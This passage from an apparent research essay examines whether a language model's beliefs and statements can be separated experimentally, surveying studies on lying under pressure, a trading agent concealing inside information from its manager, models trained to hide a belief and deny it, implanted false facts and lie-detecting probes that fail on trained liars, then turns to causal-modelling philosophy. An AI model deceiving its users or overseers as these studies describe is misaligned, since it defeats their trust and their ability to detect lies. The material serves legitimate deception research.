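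Setting R can be ambiguous if a system doesn't represent truth uniformly. It might represent truth in one way for sentences about cities and in another for sentences about numbers, so an edit that changes one kind of belief might not change the other. Several properties also coincide with truth on the sentences researchers can use for testing. Herrmann and Levinstein mention being both true and easy to verify online, and being believed by most Westerners. This matters for deception because a deceptive speaker may represent both what is true and what its listener is likely to accept. If an experimenter edits the second representation, the speaker may change what it says without changing what it believes.

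Language models may not have any representation that meets these standards. Herrmann and Levinstein say that describing them as having beliefs would then probably not be very useful. A modeller could still study how a system's reports respond to evidence, but would have no internal belief to put in the graph, and the third clause of the definition of deception could only be about the system's policy.

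## Can a language model's belief and its statements be changed separately in experiments?

A modeller who treats belief as an internal state can give it its own variable, but only experiments can show whether anyone can set that variable in a real language model. Of the fact, the belief and the statement, the fact is the easiest to change alone. If a country elects a new leader after a model's training ends, the model's beliefs and statements don't change. Experimenters can also change the statement by choosing the model's words for it. Belief is harder to change alone because experimenters have to measure it to tell whether it has changed, and most ways of measuring it rely on further statements from the model.

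### Choosing the words and leaving the facts alone

In one experiment, Shkolnikov used a random selector to choose two language models' answers. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B each read a twenty-line equipment log and received yes-or-no questions about its contents, such as whether more than five entries recorded a warning. Before each answer, Shkolnikov compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". The models gave the true answer the higher probability in most cases, but the selector ignored these probabilities and picked the false answer about 53% of the time.

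Ordinary sampling can also produce a false answer that the model ranks lower, depending on the settings. Sampling rules usually discard unlikely words, and they left the false answer available in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false.

In this experiment, the answer changes while the log and the model's preference stay fixed. But a preference is only a tendency to say one thing over another, and a model that intends to lie would prefer the false answer while believing the true one. The experiment therefore separates the statement from the model's tendency to make it, but does not test belief.

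Shkolnikov's stock-trading experiment changes the preference itself. Gemma and Qwen each play Alpha, a trading system that gets a confidential tip about a merger. Amy, the manager, later asks whether it had inside information. The prompt always includes the tip, so the fact that Alpha had inside information stays fixed. One sentence varies, telling the model either that Amy knows only what Alpha reports or that she has already seen the tip. When no money depended on the answer, both models leaned further towards concealment if Amy was unaware of the tip, Gemma by 33 percentage points and Qwen by 13.

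The effect depended heavily on how Amy phrased the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when admitting the tip meant answering "Yes", but 8 points and 1 point when it meant answering "No".

A model may not register a sentence added to its prompt. Shkolnikov also varied whether concealment would protect Alpha's profits, and asked the models questions to check that they had registered this. Their answers fell below the required standard, so the experiment can't show how payoffs affect concealment. A follow-up varied how much Amy knew, but its first run failed similar checks. In the second run, the models did not reliably distinguish partial knowledge from the other levels. The sentence about Amy therefore changed what the models preferred to say, but we don't know whether it did so by changing what they believed about Amy's beliefs.

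### Measuring belief with neutral questions

The most direct way to learn what a model believes is to ask it when it has no reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) does this with over 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model first answers a prompt that pressures it to say something false about the proposition. In separate prompts, it answers neutral questions about the same proposition three times, plus two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If the statement under pressure contradicts that belief, it counts as a lie.

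Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all since superseded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of examples and Grok 2 on 63%. They also compared the models' beliefs with the facts to distinguish honest mistakes from lies. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Models' beliefs can therefore match the facts more closely while their statements match their beliefs less closely.

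MASK keeps the fact and the proposition fixed but does not measure the model's belief during the pressured conversation. Ren and colleagues assume that the model still believes what it said when asked neutrally. They left out pressure prompts that claim new evidence because these might change the belief. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, and its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time.

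According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of MASK's six categories gives the model private facts in the system prompt and encourages it to mislead the user. This category has no belief questions because the prompt already contains the facts. The model is therefore assumed to believe them, much as Friedl and colleagues assume that an agent is never wrong about what it observes.

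Belief measured this way and the statement made under pressure can take any combination of values, because the two answers come from different conversations. But the measured belief still depends on what the model says. Suppose a model knows that a program has a bug but calls it clean in every conversation, including neutral ones. By MASK's definition, the model believes the program is clean, so it is sincere. A model that lies consistently therefore doesn't count as lying under this definition, although it is the kind of model a deception test most needs to detect.

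### Why a later question can't recover an earlier belief

Asking the question in the same conversation seems to avoid having to carry a belief from one context to another. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tried this with a version of twenty questions. One model secretly chose one of ten numbers or ten named things, and another model asked yes/no questions to identify it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the first model in the copy which option it had selected. The original game continued without the extra question.

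GPT-4o changed its answer on 43% of turns when the options were numbers and on 23% when they were named things. Most models changed their answer at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues concluded that the models' internal beliefs about their own choices were drifting.

This conclusion holds only if the model had made a choice before the question. A standard language model's state depends on the text it has processed, so the question changes that state, and the model computes its answer from the new one. Asking the question in a copy of the conversation keeps it from affecting the rest of the game, but the answer still comes from a state that includes the question. The answer shows what the model says when asked, and the model may not have made that choice earlier.

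Shkolnikov tested this by repeating the game with Gemma and Qwen in two conditions. In the first, as in the earlier example, the model was asked to choose secretly and reply "DONE". The experimental program wrote that reply and the later yes/no answers, so again no run could contain a choice of its own, and the models' later answers spread across the ten options. In the second, the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8. The models then gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift nearly vanished. When asked for the number behind the option, both models gave the right one in all 160 cases.

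In a third condition, Shkolnikov let the model pick an option at random and added the pick to the conversation. The model's later preference matched the pick in about 99% of cases. Stating the pick created a commitment that was not there before, so the later belief depended on the statement.

Shkolnikov tried a version of the question from Luo and colleagues that tells the model to override its earlier instructions. This mainly changed the answers when no choice was already in place for the model to recall. Rephrasing a question is therefore a useful check, because if the answer shifts with the wording, the question may be producing it. A stable answer is weaker evidence about belief, because answers were stable in the condition where the choice was written in the prompt and the model could look it up.

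### A new belief or a new role?

Another approach is to set a model's belief with a prompt and then observe its statements. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda give examples of prompts that seem to change what a model believes and of prompts that it treats as a script.

In one experiment, researchers told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They meant to make Gemini lie about its identity, but it was so hard to talk out of the claim that they thought the prompt had really changed its belief. A prompt that told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which is evidence that Gemini was not just obeying its instructions.

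Gemini treated the MASK prompts differently. When the researchers told it that it could stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini. In one example, it played a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president, and its reply described the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze, as a short story would. The researchers also asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Most found them less plausible than prompts from real users, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The question itself may have made the models suspicious.

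A third possibility is that the model is following an instruction to give a wrong answer, with no attempt to mislead anyone. In one test, the user says a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help them build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, an explanation that someone trying to fool the user would not have added.

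The same false sentence can come from a changed belief, a performance or an instruction, and we can't tell which from the prompt alone. With people, we look for actions that contradict their words. When a chatbot that only produces text contradicts itself, there is no obvious way to tell which sentence expresses its belief. The researchers suggest that models which use tools or write software may give better evidence, because they also act.

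### Reading belief from internal activity

Researchers can try to measure a model's beliefs without relying on its words by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts something from the model's activations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used probes on models playing games with hidden information, such as a form of poker. Beliefs read from the activations were more accurate than the beliefs the models stated, except about the secret word in a game called Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a different method of reading the activations. Both measures concerned the same fact, so a model's internal information about a fact can differ from its stated belief about it. However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and such information would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use.

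Probes can also end up measuring what a model says rather than what it believes. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) instructed models to label statements as true or false, either honestly or deceptively. Llama-3.1-8B labeled 97% of simple positive statements correctly under the honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Probes on the activations of Llama and Gemma-2-9B could predict the model's answer in both conditions. Long and colleagues take this to suggest that the models keep track of the facts and change their answer late in the computation, though they note that probes can't prove it.

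If the model does as it is told, its answer is a derived variable:

| Is the statement true? | Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Be honest | "True" |
| No | Be honest | "False" |
| Yes | Deceive | "False" |
| No | Deceive | "True" |

Any two of the instruction, the truth and the model's answer determine the third. Under either instruction alone, the truth and the answer either always match or always differ, so a probe that detects one can predict the other. Long and colleagues trained their probes separately for each instruction, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether it detects the truth or the word the model is about to say.

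Researchers can distinguish a model's representation of the facts from its representation of the appropriate answer by training one probe on both prompts that call for correct answers and prompts that call for wrong ones. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They first trained a probe on ordinary yes/no questions and found that its readings reversed when the user declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. They then added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so that the probe had to track the facts whichever answer was appropriate.

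Even the improved probe's readings reversed on some questions in longer conversations. After a conversation about whether the model was conscious, Gemma's activations marked the claim that it had conscious experiences as more factual, though they had earlier marked it as less factual. Readings on basic science barely changed. In a scripted debate between two models, the readings swung back and forth as each side spoke. Replaying a transcript from another model had a similar effect, while a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker one.

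In these experiments, the world stays fixed while the context changes both what a model would say and what the probe reads. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be playing a role that the conversation suggests. If so, measuring activations instead of words has not solved the problem of telling belief from role-play. Replaying a transcript also shows that choosing a model's earlier words can change its later internal state. Beliefs and statements could still be set separately, since earlier statements may cause later beliefs, but an experimenter can't replace a sentence and assume that later beliefs will stay the same.

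### Implanting false beliefs

Training can change a model's belief about a fact without changing the fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared a persuasive system prompt, direct editing of the model's parameters, and synthetic document finetuning, which trained the model on about 40,000 synthetic documents that presented the false fact as true.

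The tests measured effects well beyond repeating the false claim, such as whether the model used the wrong temperature when writing code for an oven. Models given the claim through prompting or through training on synthetic documents passed many of these tests, while directly edited models did poorly. When another model argued against the claim, the prompted model often gave it up, whereas the model trained on documents usually defended it.

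A standard truth probe did not detect this difference. It classified the implanted claims as true after either method, except for the most blatant falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe, on a smaller model, to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It flagged most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. This probe may have detected traces of the synthetic documents instead of disbelief, so the model does not necessarily reject a claim that the probe flags.

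Some implanted beliefs also depended on the task. A model that had learned, incorrectly, that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but labeled it false when asked to find errors in a text. This model may have no single belief variable that an experiment could set.

In most of these tests, the statements change along with the belief, because the researchers judge the belief by what the model writes. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, came closer to holding the statements fixed. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in a special tag in the prompt, aiming for a single model that would believe any new fact placed in the tag. They use "believes" to mean "behaves as if it does", and they score a response as belief if it follows the fact without mentioning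 the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts not seen in training, the score rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.86 after training on ten thousand facts.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for following the fact without naming the tag. This raised the score on several tests, but the reward acted on the same words that the score counts, so the score could have gone up even if the model had only learned not to mention its source. They warn that this training makes their behavioural results harder to trust.

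They therefore added a measure they had not used in training, the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activity partway through its computation into the words that the activity points towards. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong". The original model would not normally write as if the false fact were true, so they had it process text that the trained model had written. The original model's activity pointed to words for falsehood much more often than the trained model's did. The trained model's activity pointed to these words about as often for false facts in the tag as for true ones.

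In this comparison, the internal reading differed although the text and the real-world fact were the same. This is good evidence that what a model registers about a claim can change while its words stay fixed. But the comparison is between two versions of the model, and training may have changed more than the belief. A lack of words for falsehood is also only indirect evidence that the model accepts the claim.

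### Hiding a belief

If models can believe one thing and say another, it should be possible to train them to do so. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 such models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One type believes the user is female, and another believes the user is male. Both are meant to deny knowing if asked. In one example, the model writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny it, then denies it in its answer.

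These models allow a fairly clean comparison because the two types differ in belief but make the same denial. The belief also affects their other answers. For example, a model that believes the user is female chooses the feminine "allée" for "went" when asked to translate a sentence into French. On new tasks where the user's gender mattered, the models based on Qwen 3.6 behaved as intended 78% of the time, compared with 60% for those based on Qwen 3.5.

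But the evidence for the belief is still text. Cooney and colleagues trained the models on examples of the reasoning they wanted, and discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They acknowledge that this is circular, because they must detect the belief behind a lie to prove that a model is lying, so they can only build lying models that some method can catch. The translation test helps because it examines how the model uses the belief, but a translation is also text the model produces.

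Results for lie detectors show that the available measures agree poorly. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes and a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions. On models prompted to lie, the three detectors had median accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On models trained to lie, accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen lies that were visible in that reasoning.

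The best of the three probes reads the model's activations when it answers "did you lie?" On the models that hide the user's gender, the probe scored 0.85 when a prompt produced the behaviour and much worse when training did. An experimenter who relies on this probe could therefore reach different conclusions about whether a model has the belief, depending on whether the belief came from a prompt or from training.

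### Editing internal activity

The closest thing to an intervention on belief is to change a model's activations while it is running. *Steering* does this by adding a chosen pattern to the activations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats steering and prompting as two ways of shifting the same belief. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers. In some models, including phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect on behaviour, and the paper leaves open whether those models represent belief differently or the method failed. Because the experiments judged belief by behaviour, an edit that changed a belief but not the model's behaviour would also have looked like a failure.

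To make models more honest, Ren and colleagues trained Llama 2 models to bring their internal activity closer to that of a model told to be honest. Honesty scores rose by 6.6% for the 7B version and 13.1% for the 13B version. A similar difficulty arises here because the score compares statements with beliefs, so it can rise if either one moves towards the other.

Steering can also change more than one belief. *Stories in Space* (2026) tracked models' beliefs about features of stories, such as their emotions. Steering towards sadness often also made a model more inclined to believe that a story had related emotions, such as anger. One steering method caused less of this spillover, but it also had a smaller maximum effect on the intended belief. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering in the same direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. An instruction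 to "increase this belief" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the steering method and the point in the conversation.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) contains a way to move a belief while holding the model's next prediction fixed. Here a belief is a set of probabilities for the possible hidden states of the process that generates a sequence. Write the belief as a row vector η and let the matrix *M* convert it into probabilities for the next item. The researchers look for a change δ that makes no difference to that prediction:

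$$(\eta+\delta)M=\eta M \quad\text{whenever}\quad \delta M=0$$

For example, suppose a process has three hidden states, which produce the symbol "a" with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and otherwise produce "b". A model that is sure the process is in the second state gives "a" a probability of 0.5. A model that is split equally between the first and third states gives the same probability, since half of 0.2 plus half of 0.8 is 0.5. Nobody could tell from this prediction which belief the model holds.

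When the researchers steered models along such a δ, probes in later layers detected the new belief, especially if the steering was in the second half of the network. After earlier steering, the later layers often undid the change. In one of their test processes, *M* was invertible, so each prediction corresponded to exactly one belief and no δ existed. No experimental tool could then change the belief while keeping the next prediction the same. Whether a model's belief and its statements can be changed separately can thus depend on how much a single output reveals about the belief.

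This is the most precise separation of belief from output, but the beliefs concern patterns in sequences, and the models aren't asserting anything to a listener. The models that hide the user's gender do make assertions, but showing that their belief varies requires comparing two models with different training. A stronger test would edit one such model mid-conversation so that it switched from "allée" to the masculine "allé" but kept denying that it knew the user's gender. If the denial also changed, the experimenter would still have to work out whether the belief and the denial share a mechanism or the edit was too broad.

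## Should logically related variables ever share one causal model?

An experimenter might edit a language model's activations to change one of its beliefs. If the activations realise the belief, meaning that having the belief consists in having activations of a certain kind, the belief can't change while the activations stay the same. It would still be convenient to put both in one graph with the statement they lead to. The strictest view forbids this because it requires that each variable can be set separately from the others. Other views allow it by changing what an intervention has to hold fixed, by writing the definitions into the model as constraints, or by making the requirement depend on what the modeller treats as able to vary.

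### Leaving one of the variables out

Halpern and Hitchcock exclude logically related variables from a causal model, because a modeller who includes a variable has to make sense of every intervention on it. A definition of deception loses little if the model has no variable for truth. The three-clause definition uses truth only in requiring that φ be false, which the checking program already works out from the other variables. The modeller can no longer ask what the listener would have done if the signal had been true, but that question was ambiguous anyway.

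Keeping logically related variables out of the same model causes a bigger problem when one of them is a belief. Suppose that the reviewer's network activity, N, can take four patterns. In patterns 1 and 2 the reviewer believes that the program has a bug, and in patterns 3 and 4 it doesn't. Let B be 1 if the reviewer has this belief and 0 otherwise. Only four of the eight combinations of B and N are possible, so a modeller who follows Halpern and Hitchcock can't include both variables. A model with only B can represent the claim that the reviewer reported a bug because it believed there was one, but not an experiment that edits the activity. A model with only N can represent the edit, but the rule for working out the belief from N is then outside the model.

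On Woodward's original definitions, we can't safely treat B as a cause of the report, even if the model leaves out N.

### The exclusion objection

In Woodward's theory, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. To rule out confounding, an intervention must meet two conditions. Any effect it has on Y must go through X, and it must be statistically independent of every other cause of Y that works by a route that bypasses X.

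Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, argues that nothing could meet these conditions for a mental state. The argument assumes that mental states supervene on physical states without being reducible to them, and that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Applied to the reviewer, it goes like this:

1. The activity N causes the report. This route doesn't pass through B, because B is not a later effect of N.
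2. Any change in B comes with a change in N.
3. So anything that changes B also changes another cause of the report, which works by a separate route.
4. So nothing counts as an intervention on B with respect to the report, and B does not cause the report.

Taking N out of the model doesn't help. The definition covers every cause of the report, including those the modeller left out.

The obvious repair of counting only the causes that are in the model lets in false causes, as Baumgartner shows with an abstract graph. Suppose a lighthouse keeper pushes the barometer needle down whenever the air pressure falls. In a model with only the push, the needle and the storm, the push moves the needle, no route from the push to the storm bypasses the needle, and storms tend to follow pushes. The needle would therefore count as a cause of storms, although the real explanation is the air pressure, which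 the modeller omitted.

### Woodward's exemption

Woodward responds that the exclusion argument is wrong about which variables to hold fixed. As Baumgartner reconstructs the revised theory, an intervention on X may also change the variables that X supervenes on or is related to by definition, and the test for direct causation no longer requires holding those variables fixed. The test still requires holding all other variables fixed, so air pressure remains a confounder for the barometer.

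With this exemption, B and N can share a model. To test whether the belief causes the report, you change B, let N change with it, and keep the question and the program the same. If the report changes, B is a cause. You can run the same test on N.

Woodward supports the exemption with two comparisons. Nobody would test whether total cholesterol affects heart disease by trying to change the total while holding the amount of each kind fixed. A researcher testing whether a drug cures a disease doesn't try to give patients the drug while holding its chemical composition fixed, or conclude from the impossibility of doing so that the drug has no effect.

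Baumgartner replies that these comparisons work because total cholesterol is just the sum of its kinds, and the drug works through its chemistry. Researchers are describing one process at two levels, so neither description can confound a test of the other. But many philosophers who want beliefs to be causes also hold that beliefs can't be reduced to brain states. If a belief is something more than brain activity, a change in the report might be due to the activity alone, and the comparisons don't rule this out.

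No experiment could distinguish a graph in which both B and N have arrows to the report from one in which only N does. The graphs make different predictions only if someone changes B while holding N fixed, which nobody can do. Under Woodward's revised test, B nevertheless gets an arrow whenever changing B changes the report. Baumgartner says that this either assumes without argument that no mental states are causally idle or just adopts a convention for drawing graphs. According to Baumgartner, Woodward regards the question of which graph is right as ill-posed, since both make the same predictions about every possible manipulation.

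The exemption also gives the belief only a limited causal role. Suppose the activity that realises belief B is in an early layer and affects a later layer, which determines the report. By the revised test, B directly causes the activity in the later layer. But if the later layer is held fixed, changing B makes no difference to the report. In Baumgartner's analysis, a mental state has its own arrow only to the first physical event outside the state that realises it, and after that there is a single physical chain.

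Experimenters can show that the activity that realises a belief affects the speaker's report, but they can't show that the belief contributes anything further. This matters for a definition of deception that requires the speaker to say something *because* of what it believes, but it matters little for one that requires only that the speaker have the belief.

The exemption also covers variables related by definition, which has a stranger consequence for truth. Suppose one model contains the war-game speaker's type, its act, the truth of its signal and the listener's decision. Defending signals "I am strong" and retreating signals "I am weak". When a weak speaker defends, the signal is false and the listener holds off. If you make the speaker retreat, the signal becomes true and the listener attacks. You may change the act in this test because the signal's truth is defined from it. The truth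 of the signal therefore counts as a cause of the listener's decision, although the listener sees only the act and cannot tell whether the signal is true.

### Two models instead of one

Weslake defends higher-level causes without letting B and N share a model. On this version, a change to X counts as an intervention only if it doesn't reach Y by another route in any model that could contain the change, X and Y. Air pressure can share a model with the push, the needle and the storm, so the lighthouse keeper's push is still not an intervention. N can't share a model with B, so N can't confound a test of B. The belief causes the report in one model, and the activity causes it in another.

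For any variable, we can define others that determine its value. Weslake argues that if we had to hold all of these fixed before calling something a cause, nothing would ever qualify.

This defence assumes that the activity is enough to fix the belief. On many theories it isn't, because what a belief is about depends partly on things outside the head, such as the believer's surroundings or history. Weslake calls this position externalism. If it is right, the same pattern of activity could be a belief about one program in one setting and a belief about another program elsewhere. The activity and the setting fix the belief together, though neither does alone. Two models are then possible:

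- **Activity, belief and report.** If you hold the activity fixed and change the belief by changing the setting, the report stays the same, so the belief looks idle.
- **Setting, belief and report.** If you hold the setting fixed and change the belief by changing the activity, the report can change, so the belief looks like a cause.

For interventionists, a single suitable model is enough to establish a cause, so the belief counts as a cause. Weslake thinks this standard is too easy to meet, because the same reasoning applies to a pocket calculator. What the calculator's states mean depends on its physical state and on how people interpret it. If a model holds the interpretation fixed, changing the meaning requires changing the physical state, which changes the output. The meaning would therefore count as a cause, but it doesn't cause the calculator to display anything. Weslake concludes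 that interventionists must explain how minds differ from calculators. Anyone who explains a language model's statements by its beliefs must likewise explain how language models differ from calculators.

The truth of a signal has the same structure, with the act in place of the physical state and the speaker's type in place of the interpretation. Consider a model that contains the speaker's type, the signal's truth and the listener's decision. If the type is held at weak and the signal is made true, the speaker has to retreat, and the listener attacks. So this approach also makes truth a cause of the listener's decision.

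Woodward has a further condition, realisation independence, that would avoid this result. As Weslake describes it, an intervention must have the same effect however it is carried out. Truth fails this condition because making the signal true by changing the act changes the listener's decision, but making it true by changing the speaker's type does not. The reviewer's belief passes if patterns 1 and 2 lead to the same report. It might well fail in practice, given how much the effect of steering varied within a conversation in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues.

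The condition also seems to rule out ordinary causes. We say that the presence of air causes a struck match to light. If you remove the oxygen, the match won't light, but if you remove the other gases and leave the oxygen, it will. The effect of removing "air" therefore depends on how you do it. Weslake takes examples like this to count against the condition. Hoffmann-Kolss gives a different argument against it in *Interventionism and Higher-level Causation* (2014).

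Hoffmann-Kolss also criticises a bolder defence of higher-level causes, on which the higher-level property is sometimes the only cause. In the reviewer's case, switching from pattern 1 to pattern 3 changes the report, so the pattern passes Woodward's test. The fact that switching from pattern 1 to pattern 2 leaves the report unchanged doesn't show that the belief is the only cause. The exclusion dispute remains open. Gebharter and Sekatskaya build what they regard as the strongest interventionist version of the exclusion argument and then propose a way round it.

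### Constraints alongside equations

In a standard causal model, you can set LDL cholesterol to 120, HDL to 70 and their total to 180, although 120 and 70 make 190. Beckers and colleagues let the modeller rule out such combinations by adding a set C to the variables and equations. C contains every combination of values that the modeller allows, including the values of the exogenous variables. A combination is a solution only if it satisfies the equations and belongs to C. Some variables need no equation, because C determines their values.

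Suppose one researcher records temperature in Celsius (TC), another records it in Fahrenheit (TF), and both study heatstroke. The constraint is TF = 1.8 × TC + 32. The weather, U, determines TC by the equation TC = U, and a patient gets heatstroke if TC is at least 40. TF has no equation. On a day when U is 35, TC is 35, so the constraint gives TF = 95, and the patient does not get heatstroke.

If you set TC to 40, the constraint makes TF 104 and the patient gets heatstroke. If you instead set TF to 104, the equation TC = U still holds, so TC stays at 35. But 35°C is 95°F, so the intervention has no solution that satisfies both the equations and the constraint.

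Beckers and colleagues therefore add an operation, written disc(), that disconnects a variable from its equation. Its value then depends only on the constraints. If you disconnect TC and set TF to 104, TC has to be 40 and the patient gets heatstroke. In general, the claim

$$[\mathrm{disc}(\vec X),\ \vec Y\leftarrow\vec y\,]\,\varphi$$

is true if φ holds in every solution that remains once you delete the equations for the variables in X and set the variables in Y to the values y.

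When there are no solutions, any φ holds in every solution. So it is true that the patient would get heatstroke if you set TF to 104 without disconnecting anything, and also true that the patient would not. The same thing happened with Martha's silent "hello". Beckers and colleagues can at least detect the problem, because they can also state in their language that an intervention has some solution.

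Total cholesterol is an example where several variables could absorb a change. This version of the example has three kinds of cholesterol: LDL, which builds up plaque in the arteries; HDL, which helps to clear it; and VLDL, which raises the level of triglycerides, which are also harmful. Doctors have a practical reason to want the total in the same model. LDL and VLDL are hard to measure directly, so they estimate VLDL from triglycerides and then calculate LDL from the total.

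In an invented example, a patient has an LDL of 120, an HDL of 50 and a VLDL of 30, for a total cholesterol of 200. You set the total to 220.

| Disconnected from its equation | Result | Effect on plaque |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No solution | None defined |
| LDL | LDL rises to 140 | More |
| HDL | HDL rises to 70 | Less |
| VLDL | VLDL rises to 50 | More |
| All three | Any amounts that add up to 220 | Could go either way |

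The last row is an ambiguous intervention in the strict sense, because there are many ways to carry out the instruction, with different effects. Choosing what to disconnect removes the ambiguity by specifying how to carry out the instruction.

In another of their examples, the model describes a point in a plane by its horizontal and vertical coordinates, its distance from the origin and its angle. If the point starts at (3, 4), which is 5 units from the origin, you could set its horizontal coordinate to 4 by sliding it sideways to (4, 4), moving it directly away from the origin to about (4, 5.3), or rotating it around the origin to (4, 3). Each move corresponds to disconnecting a different pair of variables. You couldn't set the horizontal coordinate to 6 by rotation, because no point 5 units from the origin has a horizontal coordinate of 6.

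### Setting the truth in the war game

The same method lets us add truth to the war game. Let X be 1 if the speaker is strong, M be 1 if it defends, and A be 1 if the listener attacks. The speaker always defends, and the listener attacks only after a retreat, so the equations are

$$X=U,\qquad M=1,\qquad A=1-M$$

where U is the exogenous variable that determines the speaker's strength. T has no equation. The constraint is that T = 1 exactly when M matches X.

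When the speaker is weak (U = 0), it defends, its signal is false, and the listener holds off. We then set T to 1.

| Disconnected | Speaker | Act | Listener | Speaker's payoff | Listener's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention (T = 0) | Weak | Defends | Holds off | 2 | 0 |
| Nothing | No solution | | | | |
| The fact (X) | Strong | Defends | Holds off | 3 | 1 |
| The utterance (M) | Weak | Retreats | Attacks | 1 | 1 |

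If you disconnect nothing, the equations keep the speaker weak and make it defend, which contradicts the constraint. If you disconnect the fact, the speaker becomes strong and the listener leaves it alone. If you disconnect the utterance, the weak speaker retreats and the listener attacks. Disconnecting both gives two solutions, shown in the last two rows of the table.

Making the signal true either raises or lowers the speaker's payoff by 1. The listener gains 1 either way, because a listener who attacks only after a retreat makes the right choice exactly when the signal is true. An intervention can therefore have an ambiguous effect on one variable and a clear effect on another.

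Whether you can make a signal true or false by changing the fact it describes depends on the speaker's policy. An honest speaker follows the policy M = X, so changing X can't make its signal false. If you make the speaker weak, it retreats, and if you make it strong, it defends, so its signal is true in both cases. To make the signal false, you have to set M directly, which removes the honest policy. A test of whether a speaker *intends* its signal to be false would therefore have to guarantee a false signal under the honest policy, the one we most want to compare, and that is impossible.

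The three-clause definition avoids this problem because it tests whether the speaker intends the listener's decision, which is an ordinary variable. The everyday notion of deception, in which the speaker aims at a false belief, doesn't avoid it so easily. Whether the listener has a false belief depends by definition on both the belief and the fact, so anyone who guarantees a false belief in the model has to choose which of the two to change.

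Constraints add less to a causal model than they seem to. Beckers and colleagues prove that in models with finitely many values, disconnecting a variable amounts to considering every value it could be set to. Disconnecting the fact X and setting the truth variable T to 1 is therefore the same as trying both X = 0 and X = 1 with T = 1. Only X = 1 has a solution, and it is the one you would get by setting X to 1 in a model without T. In this example, T has no effects beyond those of X and the utterance.

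Constraints offer a way to combine measurements. Beckers and colleagues have in mind researchers who study the same thing with different instruments or units. One team might record only whether each of a system's answers was true, and another might record the answers and the facts. A model with the constraint can use both sets of data.

The method also applies to the reviewer's belief, B, and its network activity, N, with the constraint that B = 1 exactly when N is pattern 1 or 2. Setting B to 1 with N disconnected has two solutions, one for each pattern, and is ambiguous if they lead to different reports. Disconnecting N explicitly lets it change along with B, which Woodward's exemption allows by a general rule. In real systems the constraint would rarely hold exactly, because a probe that reads beliefs from activations makes mistakes. Beckers and colleagues suggest extending their models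 to allow small deviations but leave this for later work, along with a systematic account of which interventions are meaningful.

When a causal model includes logically related variables, any clause in a definition of deception that involves setting a derived variable must also specify what to disconnect. The constraints don't determine the right choice.

### Could there have been a second train?

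The disagreement so far has been about what to do with impossible combinations, but McDonald asks what makes a combination impossible. In the example of the engineer's switch, the variables for the left and right tracks seemed to break the rule because one train can't be on both. But there could have been a second train. If the number of trains can vary, both tracks could be occupied at once, so two variables are legitimate, and McDonald takes the switch to be a cause of the arrival. If the number is fixed at one, the tracks can't both be occupied, so they can't have separate variables, and the switch is not a cause.

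Another train is logically possible, so a rule based only on logical possibility permits the two variables and gives the verdict that most people reject. McDonald proposes that a model meets the requirement only relative to a *modal profile*, a specification of how the situation could have gone.

McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that a model's equations also depend on the modal profile. Alice is a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes scarlet and cyan paint chips. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks. If we hold the factory's output fixed, she would peck if the chip were red, because any red chip in the yard is scarlet. If the chip could have been any shade, she might not peck at a red one. So a model in which the chip's being red makes Alice peck is accurate on the narrow profile, which includes only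 the factory's colors, and inaccurate on the wide one, which includes every shade.

McDonald concludes that causation itself is relative to a modal profile. Once we have chosen a profile, what causes what is not up to us. The drawback is that no causal structure is uniquely correct, since different profiles can give different and equally correct answers.

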